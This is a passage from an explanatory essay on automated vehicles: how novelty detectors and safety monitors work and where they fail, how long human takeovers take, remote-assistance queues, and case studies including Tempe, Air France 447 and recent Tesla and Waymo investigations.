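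The problem is worse when an unusual event affects a whole city. CBS News mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. A power cut can turn off hundreds of traffic lights within a second, so many cars face the same unfamiliar scene at once. If each car stops, as its designers intended, together they can block streets that ambulances need. A minimal risk condition designed to be safe for one car may not be safe when many cars reach it together.

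Identical software also lets a regulator learn more from a single failure. If one person drives round a police traffic break, the state can take away her licence but learns very little about other drivers. When a Waymo does it, any car with the same software might too, so it makes sense to restrict them all until the company finds the cause. If the repair is incomplete, as it may have been with the school buses, every car still has the fault.

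## Whether a machine can tell that a scene is beyond it

A takeover request from a Level 3 car, or a driverless car's call for help, depends on a novelty detector, the part of the software that estimates whether the system can handle the current input.

### How novelty detectors work

Most detectors reduce an image to a single number and raise an alarm when the number passes a threshold. Engineers usually use ordinary images to set the threshold, for example so that one in a hundred triggers a false alarm. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the number.

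The simplest source is the model's own confidence. A recognition network gives each label k a raw score, z_k, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The detector takes the highest of these probabilities and raises an alarm if it is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2017 that this does much better than chance, because networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images. But the formula only compares the labels with one another. Suppose a network has only three labels and receives a photograph of a dog, then one of a bear.

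| Photograph | Score for car | Score for pedestrian | Score for dog | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 4 | 9 | 99.1% | −9.0 |
| Bear | −2 | −1 | 4 | 99.1% | −4.0 |

The bear matches every label worse than the dog does, but by the same amount each time, so the confidence is identical. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and others proposed in 2020, keeps the information that the probabilities throw away. In its simplest form it is

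E = −ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

An alarm threshold of −6 would pass the dog and flag the bear. In one of Liu's tests on small photographs, the threshold for each method let through 95 per cent of ordinary images. The share of unfamiliar images that also got through was 18 percentage points lower with energy than with confidence. Energy still fails if the bear's fur gets a high score for "dog", and nothing in ordinary training prevents that.

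Other detectors compare a new image's features with those of the training images. Features are the few hundred or few thousand numbers that a network computes from an image just before it scores the labels. Engineers store the training images' features, and the detector measures how far the new image's features are from the nearest stored ones, or from the average for each label. The distance between the bear and the dogs depends on what the network learned to measure. If fur and four legs were enough to separate dogs from cars and pedestrians, the bear's features may be close to those of the dogs.

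Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and check whether they disagree. Training teaches them all to give the same answers on ordinary images. On an image of a bear, two might answer "dog", one "pedestrian" and two "background", and that disagreement is a good reason to raise an alarm. However, five networks need about five times the computing, and networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so all five may answer "dog".

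The last method compares sensors. If the camera software marks a lane as empty but the lidar measures a solid surface in it, the detector raises an alarm. Tesla's camera-only cars can't make this comparison. Even in cars that can, comparing positions wouldn't reveal what a police officer's gesture means.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

A threshold on confidence is easier to choose if confidence matches accuracy. A model is calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent. Modern networks are often overconfident, and the usual repair is to divide all the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by 2 lowers the confidence for both the dog and the bear from 99 per cent to 88, so the repair makes confidence match accuracy better on average but doesn't help separate the bear from the dog. Yaniv Ovadia and others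 found in 2019 that networks repaired in this way on clean images became badly calibrated again as the images became more distorted.

Conformal prediction offers something stronger, a guarantee that holds however poor the model is. One version works like this.

1. Engineers set aside 999 labelled images that the model did not train on.
2. For each image they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
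3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and note the 950th. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new image, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.3, so that its error score would be 0.7 or less.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the list will contain the correct label at least 95 per cent of the time. This is because the new image's error score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, and the correct label is on the list for 950 of them. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but its lists are longer. A car could slow down or ask for help when the list is empty or contains both "plastic bag" and "pedestrian".

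The argument assumes that new scenes come from the same source as the earlier ones. In fog, error scores rise, and many more than 5 per cent may exceed 0.7. No list can be right for the bear, because the correct label isn't available. The 95 per cent is also an average over all scenes. If one scene in 10,000 is novel, the lists could be wrong on every novel scene and the average would fall by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

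The same ranking method can produce a novelty detector that falsely flags no more than 1 per cent of ordinary scenes. But nobody can give a similar guarantee about the share of novel scenes it will catch, because that would require a representative sample of such scenes.

### Limits on learning to detect the unknown

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data could get as close as we like to the best possible detector, given enough of that data, no matter what kind of unfamiliar data turned up later. They proved that in general it can't when the two kinds of data overlap. For example, a man in a high-visibility jacket who raises his arm at the roadside may be greeting a friend or stopping the traffic. If the images are the same, no detector can tell the cases apart.

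Separating the two kinds of data doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues found that a standard type of network can learn detection in the separated case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible 224-by-224-pixel colour images has more than 360,000 digits. The researchers conclude that no one should expect a detector to work everywhere, though detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

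Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more hopeful. They confirm that detection isn't always learnable, even when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, because we can't tell from the data whether a gap between training images is ordinary road that no one photographed or something new. But suppose we know that unfamiliar images always lie more than some distance τ from every familiar one. Then a detector can accept any image within τ of a training image, since it must be familiar, and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms dwindle as the training set covers more of the familiar images.

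Filling in the range of ordinary images can take an enormous amount of data. If images varied in only two ways, and we divided each into ten steps, we would need 100 examples to cover every combination. With ten kinds of variation, we would need ten billion. Unless the range of ordinary images has a known limit, nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough. The theorem also assumes the gap, which is plausible for an overturned trailer but much less so for an officer whose picture resembles thousands in the training set. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice partly because the usual benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind.

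### Results on road images

Judging a whole image as familiar or unfamiliar isn't much use for a car, because a bear may fill only a small part of it. Pixel-level benchmarks therefore test how well a detector finds the parts of a road image that show something outside the known labels. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Robin Chan and others released in 2021, includes a set of 100 test images containing things such as animals and strange vehicles. The detector gives every pixel an anomaly score. Researchers then lower the threshold until the detector catches 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels, and count how many ordinary pixels it also flags.

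Plain confidence wrongly flagged about 72 per cent of ordinary pixels. By 2023 a method called RbA, which looks for regions that match none of the known labels, had cut this to about 5 per cent, and later methods have gone a little lower. That is a great improvement in two years, but RbA was also trained on road scenes with unrelated objects pasted in, which are anomalies of a sort. Five per cent of a two-megapixel image is still about 100,000 pixels, although software can discard small scattered patches.

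Anomalies are also far more common in the test images than on an ordinary drive. They cover about a seventh of the pixels, and engineers chose nearly every image because it contains one. A detector that does well on this test can find an anomaly in an image known to contain one. On the road, it must also avoid false alarms through hours of ordinary images, and ideally it should ignore novel objects that don't affect the driving, such as a giant inflatable gorilla outside a car showroom.

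### One true alarm in 106

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Fang and colleagues note that AUC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar images are. On the road, though, their frequency largely determines whether an alarm is useful.

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is beyond the system, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those scenes while falsely flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In a million scenes:

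- 100 are beyond the system, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are not, and it flags 9,999 of them anyway.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106. For half to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one in 10,500 ordinary scenes.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the scenes that are beyond the system. If the detector's scores for ordinary scenes and for scenes beyond the system follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags only one ordinary scene in 10,000 would catch about 60 per cent of the scenes beyond the system instead of 95 per cent. The million scenes would then produce about 160 alarms, 60 of them correct. The car would drive without an alarm through 40 scenes it couldn't handle, up from five.

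How often the detector would interrupt a driver depends on what counts as a scene. If a new scene begins every ten seconds, the original detector would sound an alarm about every 16 minutes and give a correct one about once in 29 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day would get three or four alarms a day, of which about one a month would be correct. With nearly all the alarms false, she would be in much the same position as the people who missed hazards in dashboard clips because so few clips contained one.

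The same detector would be more tolerable for remote staff. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's 340 miles per assistant-hour amount to 17 hours of driving and about 6,100 scenes, which would produce 62 alarms. If each took 30 seconds, the assistant would be busy for half of every hour and would see a real problem about once in two hours. A company can afford to staff that workload, but an assistant who has approved a hundred sensible plans in a row may approve the next one without much thought.

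Engineers can ease the trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm might only make the car slow slightly and examine a few more frames. Even small reactions can cause problems, however. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 because Teslas were losing 10 to 20 mph at motorway speeds with nothing in front of them. Complaints had increased after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, but they also rose after publicity about a related recall, so the change of sensors may not explain all of them. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, there were 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the agency closed the case, citing Tesla's software updates and the low hazard.

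### Tesla's visibility monitor

A car that brakes for fewer false alarms may also miss more real hazards. As part of investigation EA26002 into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system, NHTSA has asked Tesla whether this happened. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. The investigation concerns whether that software works.

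NHTSA began investigating four crashes in October 2024 and moved to a fuller engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more incidents. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the monitor in the crashes the agency had reviewed either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor failed at the same time as the main system, when it was most needed.

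The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it under the federal crash-reporting order on 27 June 2024 and began developing an improved monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the improved monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also claimed a more basic remedy, telling investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA noted this claim when it closed the first stage of the investigation. The agency did not yet know which cars had the improved monitor.

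Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. When it warns a driver in time and she brakes, there is usually no crash to investigate, so its successes are missing from the sample. Some failures are probably missing too. Tesla told the agency that it couldn't identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling.

In July, NHTSA demanded the numbers that would settle the matter. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time the driver has left before the system disengages. It also asks for thresholds, counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and monthly mileage in each driving mode, from which it could work out rates. Another question is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.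 Making an alert less noticeable is a natural response to frequent false alarms, but it also makes drivers more likely to miss a correct one.

Some of NHTSA's questions concern what drivers have been led to expect. The agency lists public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. In another question, it requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

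Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and false braking. Outsiders may learn little from the replies. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the agency's page for the case were either fully redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

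Bad visibility should be one of the easiest limits for a car to notice, so Tesla can't use the theorems about detecting the unknown as much of an excuse. Engineers know what glare and fog look like and can collect as many examples as they want. Bad visibility is also fairly common. If one scene in 100 had severe glare, the detector that was right once in 106 alarms would be right in about half of them.

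### A clear view of a misunderstood scene

Even a perfect visibility monitor would not help a car that has a clear view and misreads it. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car with two officers inside. The driver told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged, Digital Trends reports. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was on, or established that anything limited its view. A separate NHTSA investigation covers 58 incidents in which FSD broke traffic law, including 14 crashes. Poor visibility may have contributed to some of these, but a car can also break traffic law with a clear view.

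The software can check for degraded sight by examining the image, for example by testing whether lane markings 100 metres away are still visible. To detect a misunderstanding, it has to check its own interpretation, usually with only the model that produced it. The Waymo that moved off after losing sight of a police officer had interpreted his signal correctly, and the junction looked clear, so there was no obvious sign of a problem. With the officer at the red light, every object is familiar and recognition confidence may be high, so the energy and distance scores could look normal.

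One remedy is to monitor predictions instead of images. If the software predicts that cars will wait at a red light but they keep driving through, something about the junction must differ from what it assumed. This could flag the scene with the officer even if the software has no label for her gesture. It works only after other people have reacted, so it can't help the first car in the queue. A language model can also check a scene for anything that changes the usual rules, but if it was trained on the same images as the driving model, both may miss the same thing.

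### Monitoring a runway detector

Aviation regulators have tried to make the check independent from the start. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company, published a study of how a neural network might be approved for use in aircraft. Their example was a landing aid that uses a network to find the runway in camera images. They paired the network with a separate monitor so that safety doesn't depend on the network detecting its own mistakes.

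The monitor can catch an error without detecting novelty, because it compares the network's answer with facts that didn't come from the network. Suppose satellite navigation puts an aircraft 1,500 metres from a runway that a database lists as 30 metres wide. The runway should then span about 1.1 degrees of the view. If the network has instead picked out a parallel taxiway 15 metres wide, its answer will span only about 0.6 degrees. The monitor can reject that answer even if the network is entirely confident and the image is sharp and ordinary.

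Independence also makes the safety case easier to make. For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Two components that each fail far more often can meet the target together if they rarely fail at the same time. A monitor that used the same camera images as the network, or the network's own features, would be more likely to fail when the network does.

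Pilots have two advantages over drivers here. If the monitor rejects the network's answer early enough, the crew can climb away and try again. More importantly, runways are surveyed and don't move, so the monitor can check the network's answer against their known positions. Roads offer a few comparable facts. Some road authorities publish digital notices of lane closures, and a car could compare its interpretation of a row of cones with those. But the notices are often late or incomplete, and no database lists an officer who stepped into the junction a minute ago.

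## Whether a person can step in soon enough

Even when a car's alarm goes off in time, someone has to act on it. Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) comes up behind a patrol car weaving across the lanes in a police traffic break. The software can't interpret the maneuver and sends a takeover request to the driver, who is reading email.

She has to notice the chime, look up and find the patrol car. She then has to understand that the weaving is deliberate and applies to her, and decide to stay behind the car. Her hands may reach the wheel while she is still working this out. After she first steers or brakes, she needs more time to get back to driving steadily. A strange scene mainly makes understanding and deciding take longer, since the chime and the reach for the wheel are the same whatever is on the road.

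### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels about 82 metres in that time.

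The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed so much. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown. The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study. Rows with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 |
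| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 |
| Getting a request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only* | −1.41 |

Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, linked shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and somewhat more crashes. Like Zhang and colleagues, it found that drivers take over faster when they receive a request and slower when they have a longer time budget. But it found faster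 takeovers in heavy traffic and slower ones after urgent requests, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. The average effect of traffic or urgency therefore does not reliably predict takeover times on a particular road.

Drivers who meet something new probably take longer than 2.72 seconds to step in. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and people were a second faster the second time. But nearly all the studies used simulators, which could have made people slower, since someone who knows she can't be hurt has less reason to hurry.

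Cars don't always give even this much time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. On average, the cars issued takeover requests about half a second before they left the lane.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The average driver doesn't cause most of the failed takeovers. Suppose two groups of drivers both average 2.8 seconds, but the second group varies more. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape for reaction times, the slow ends might look like this:

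| | Spread of log time | Slower than 7 seconds | Slower than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.4 | 0.6% | 1 in 2,800 |
| Second group | 0.7 | 4.9% | 1 in 66 |

The two groups have the same average, but more than 40 times as many drivers in the second group would miss a ten-second deadline. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own data. Collisions depend on outliers, such as a driver who is asleep, but experimenters usually leave out people who never respond, because they have no takeover time to average.

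UN Regulation 157 accounts for drivers who are slow to take over by requiring a Level 3 car to stop itself if the driver hasn't responded. This is sensible, but it works only if the car can still stop safely in a scene it has just failed to interpret.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on how much time a car should give a driver to take over. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, but some of the studies it cites found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the scene after that long. Recommended times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took their first action after 2.65 seconds and the recommended times left them another 6, so most of the time they needed came after they had nominally taken over.

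Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to decide how much time to allow for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. They warn against too long a buffer, since a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm. A car can probably predict some of the delay from where the driver is looking and whether her hands are full. Predicting how long she will need to understand a scene will be much harder when the car's own system can't interpret it.

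### Hands on the wheel

Many cars check that a driver is ready by detecting hands on the wheel, which is easy to measure. Some of the research that Liang and colleagues cite found that drivers get their hands and feet into position about as quickly in one scenario as in another. The movement is close to a reflex. If it takes the same time in a confusing scene as in a simple one, it can't show whether the driver has understood the scene.

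Keeping track of a changing scene may matter more. In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 experiment, the main factor in whether drivers avoided a collision was working memory, which holds and updates information over a few seconds. Drivers who were better at suppressing impulses crashed more often, perhaps because they hesitated.

Even drivers who take over early are not immediately out of danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers on real roads by people using supervised driver assistance. They left out cases where the driver was only turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second.

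In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead at handover. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after handover than in the five before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after handover. Half of the conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve, and a quarter took more than five.

Some of this is unavoidable. If the gap is s, the closing speed is c and the driver's car is slowing relative to the one ahead at rate b, the time to collision changes at the rate

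−1 + s·b/c²

With a 30-metre gap closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is three seconds. It keeps falling until the deceleration b exceeds 100/30, or about 3.3 m/s², which is fairly hard braking. Drivers also tend to take over when a gap is already closing fast, so the figures don't prove that the handover made things worse, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if the drivers had left it on. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many clearly were, so a driver who has just looked up from her email would start from a worse position.

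### Steering a car that feels different

A driver may also have to relearn how the car steers. At higher speeds, the same turn of the wheel moves a car sideways faster, and drivers normally adjust to this without thinking. If the car has sped up under automation since the driver last steered, she has had no practice at the new speed.

Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, imitated this on a test track by changing the steering instead of the speed. Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford University, reports that 22 drivers repeatedly drove a 15-second course with one lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start each time. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1. To turn the front wheels by 2°, a driver then had to turn the steering wheel by 4° instead of 30°.

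The drivers knew about the change to the steering and could try it out on the straight. They still wobbled through the lane change at first, although they all completed it. When the researchers restored the normal steering ratio, drivers turned the wheel too little. Changing only how heavy the steering felt did not cause these problems.

Making the steering 7.5 times as sensitive was an extreme change. For a small steering angle, sideways acceleration rises roughly with the square of speed, so the change is like handing over control at 30 mph and taking it back at about 80. Smaller changes would presumably cause smaller errors. But these drivers were changing lanes on an empty track, and a similar wobble while swerving round a fallen sofa could put a car into the next lane.

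In *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) tested whether drivers could adjust just by watching the road go by. They put 20 people in a simulated car that steered itself round a bend for 10 to 12 seconds before each person took over. By moving the texture of the ground, the researchers could make the car seem 50 per cent faster or slower than it was.

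When the false speed was present while people steered, they cut the bend or ran wide, as expected. When it was present only during the automated part, they made no clear steering error afterwards. Mole and colleagues conclude that people probably hadn't adjusted to the false speed while they were only watching. If so, they wouldn't adjust to a real change of speed until after taking over. Mole and colleagues report that drivers in the track experiment needed one to two minutes to adjust. The simulator result is indirect, because it depends on the absence of an error, and ten seconds of watching may have been too short. Still, it favours arrangements in which the driver never stops steering.

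### Attention fades

Most takeover experiments last less than an hour and include several emergencies, so they can't reproduce months of uneventful commuting. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, with an occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

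Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some argue that sustained watching is tiring because it is hard work, while others think it is so undemanding that people's minds wander. The remedy depends on which is right, because a tired driver needs a rest and a bored one needs something to do. Evidence from cars is less clear than Mackworth's. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the research on supervised automation as mixed, with only some studies finding that it leaves drivers with an unsuitable mental workload.

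Watching a dial in a laboratory also leaves out distraction. Mackworth's volunteers had nothing else to look at, while a driver whose car seems to be driving well may be tempted to look at a phone.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and had street lighting. The sequence below follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

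| Seconds before impact | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changed to "other" and planned to steer round a stationary object |
| 1.2 | It changed back to "bicycle", now on a collision course, and began a one-second delay meant to prevent false alarms |
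| 0.2 | It began to slow down and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which at 40 mph is about 100 metres away. A car braking at 8 m/s² can stop from that speed in about 47 metres, even with 1.5 seconds to react. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking across the road. Anything moving steadily into the car's lane was a reason to brake, almost regardless of its label.

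The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. She was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road, and they named her failure to watch it as the probable cause.

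They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing little about the complacency that automation encourages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking while its own software was driving. This in effect left one person's attention as the only protection against the software's mistakes. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

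An alert 0.2 seconds before a crash gives anyone relying on it too little time to step in, however fast they are. Even a slow operator could have stepped in soon enough if she had been watching from the start.

### Air France 447

More time doesn't guarantee that a person will understand. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence.

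They needed only to hold the nose and engine power roughly steady until the readings returned. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to support the aircraft, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the crew failed to make sense of the situation in the first minute. The aircraft hit the Atlantic within four and a half minutes of the first trouble, killing all 228 people aboard.

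FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash* quotes BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, which attributed the excessive control movements partly to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The pilots had also had little training in handling an airliner manually at that height, where it responds more sensitively. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Like the drivers on the Stanford track, the pilots took over a machine that responded differently from what they were used to, but they also had to work out what had failed.

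Abbink attributes the success of traded control in aviation to pilots having training, a colleague beside them and time. This crew had all three, though too little training of the right kind. The crash shows how a minor fault that would have passed by itself can become fatal when people misunderstand it. It isn't evidence that pilots usually fail at such handovers, because other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and flown on safely.

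### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

A remote assistant for a stopped car is neither startled nor short of time, but he can still misread the scene. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The weather was clear, the bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

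An automated car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Novi, Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The investigators have not yet determined why the assistant answered incorrectly.

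The car behaved correctly until it asked for help. It had stopped before any other vehicle did, and would have stayed within the law by staying put. A needless wait would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while moving off put children at risk, so the software should arguably have required much stronger evidence for "No" than for "Yes". But the episode doesn't support keeping a driver in the car either, since five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus.

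A remote operator who drives the car can steer badly as well as misjudge the scene. Tesla robotaxis crashed in July 2025 and January 2026 while remote operators were driving them. Two crashes are too few to establish a crash rate, which would also require knowing how often operators drive. But Tesla limits its remote operators to 10 mph, so low speed evidently doesn't prevent mistakes.

### Delay and understanding

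A remote assistant can take much longer to understand a scene than the network takes to carry messages, though debates about remote help often focus on the network. If each message takes a quarter of a second and the assistant needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a request and reply take 10.5 seconds in total, and a connection twice as fast would save only a quarter of a second. That saving hardly matters for a car waiting at the kerb, but network delay affects every steering correction a remote driver makes.

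Understanding a scene takes longer through cameras, partly because the assistant hasn't seen how it developed. He also can't feel the car brake, lean over to see past a van or wind down a window to ask a police officer what she wants. A system could replay the last ten seconds for him, which would give him an advantage over a driver who has just looked up. The replay would help him tell a traffic break from a drunk driver, if he has time to watch it.

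### When every car asks at once

A company can share a small staff among many cars because the cars usually need help at different times. If 70 assistants spend an average of 30 seconds on each request and requests arrive independently, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of less than five seconds, even when the assistants are busy 90 per cent of the time. The wait is short because a large pool can absorb ordinary fluctuations in demand.

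But a power cut makes the requests arrive together. If 700 cars send requests at once, the same 70 people need ten rounds to handle them, and the last cars wait about four and a half minutes before anyone looks at their requests. Each car may then reach another dark traffic light at the next junction and send another request.

The San Francisco power cut that stopped Waymo's cars in December 2025 seems to have produced a surge like this. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the missing lights confused the cars. Waymo gave a slightly different explanation. It said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 that day, but that they sometimes sent requests for confirmation, and a spike in these requests caused delays.

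If Waymo is right, the cars' caution led to much of the disruption. Asking a person for confirmation causes little trouble when one signal fails but a lot when hundreds do. Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so it makes more sense to let cars proceed without confirmation once many of them report the same problem. However, this removes the human check in the conditions where the company had wanted it.

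### Whether the car can wait

Whether remote help is good enough depends mostly on whether the car can stop where it is. The times in the table are rough.

| Scene | Time before someone must act | Is it safe to stop and wait? | Who can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer at a red light | Several seconds or more | Usually, unless the car blocks her traffic | Driver or remote assistant |
| Stopped school bus | None, once the car has stopped | Yes | Driver or remote assistant |
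| Pedestrian crossing at Tempe | Less than 6 seconds | Yes, if the car brakes at once | The car, or a driver already watching |
| Sofa falling on a motorway | 1 to 3 seconds | Only if traffic behind can stop | The car, or a driver already watching |
| Loss of airspeed readings in flight | Up to a few minutes | Impossible | The crew |

How safely a stopped car can wait for remote help depends largely on the speed of the traffic around it. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The street was slow and by a school, so other drivers could see the car and stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 25 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 101 metres from 67 mph. On a motorway, she may not see a stopped car from that far away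 if it is just beyond a bend or in fog.

Some places are always dangerous to stop in, such as a railway crossing, a flooding road or the exit of a fire station. The danger grows while a car waits there for a person to answer, so the car has to leave promptly. Engineers can program it not to enter a railway crossing unless the far side is clear, because crossings are on the map. But a flood or a fire may reach a car that has already stopped, and its passengers may then have to get out before anyone answers.

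## Whether a person and a machine together beat either alone

A driver and a car's software can correct each other only on scenes that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The number of these scenes depends on each one's accuracy and on their error consistency, κ, which measures how much their mistakes coincide beyond chance.

### How often both fail

Suppose a person and a machine each get 90 per cent of scenes right. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the errors overlap, we can work out the figure from κ. The formula that Geirhos and colleagues use rearranges to give the share of scenes on which the two are both right or both wrong:

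c_obs = c_exp + κ·(1 − c_exp)

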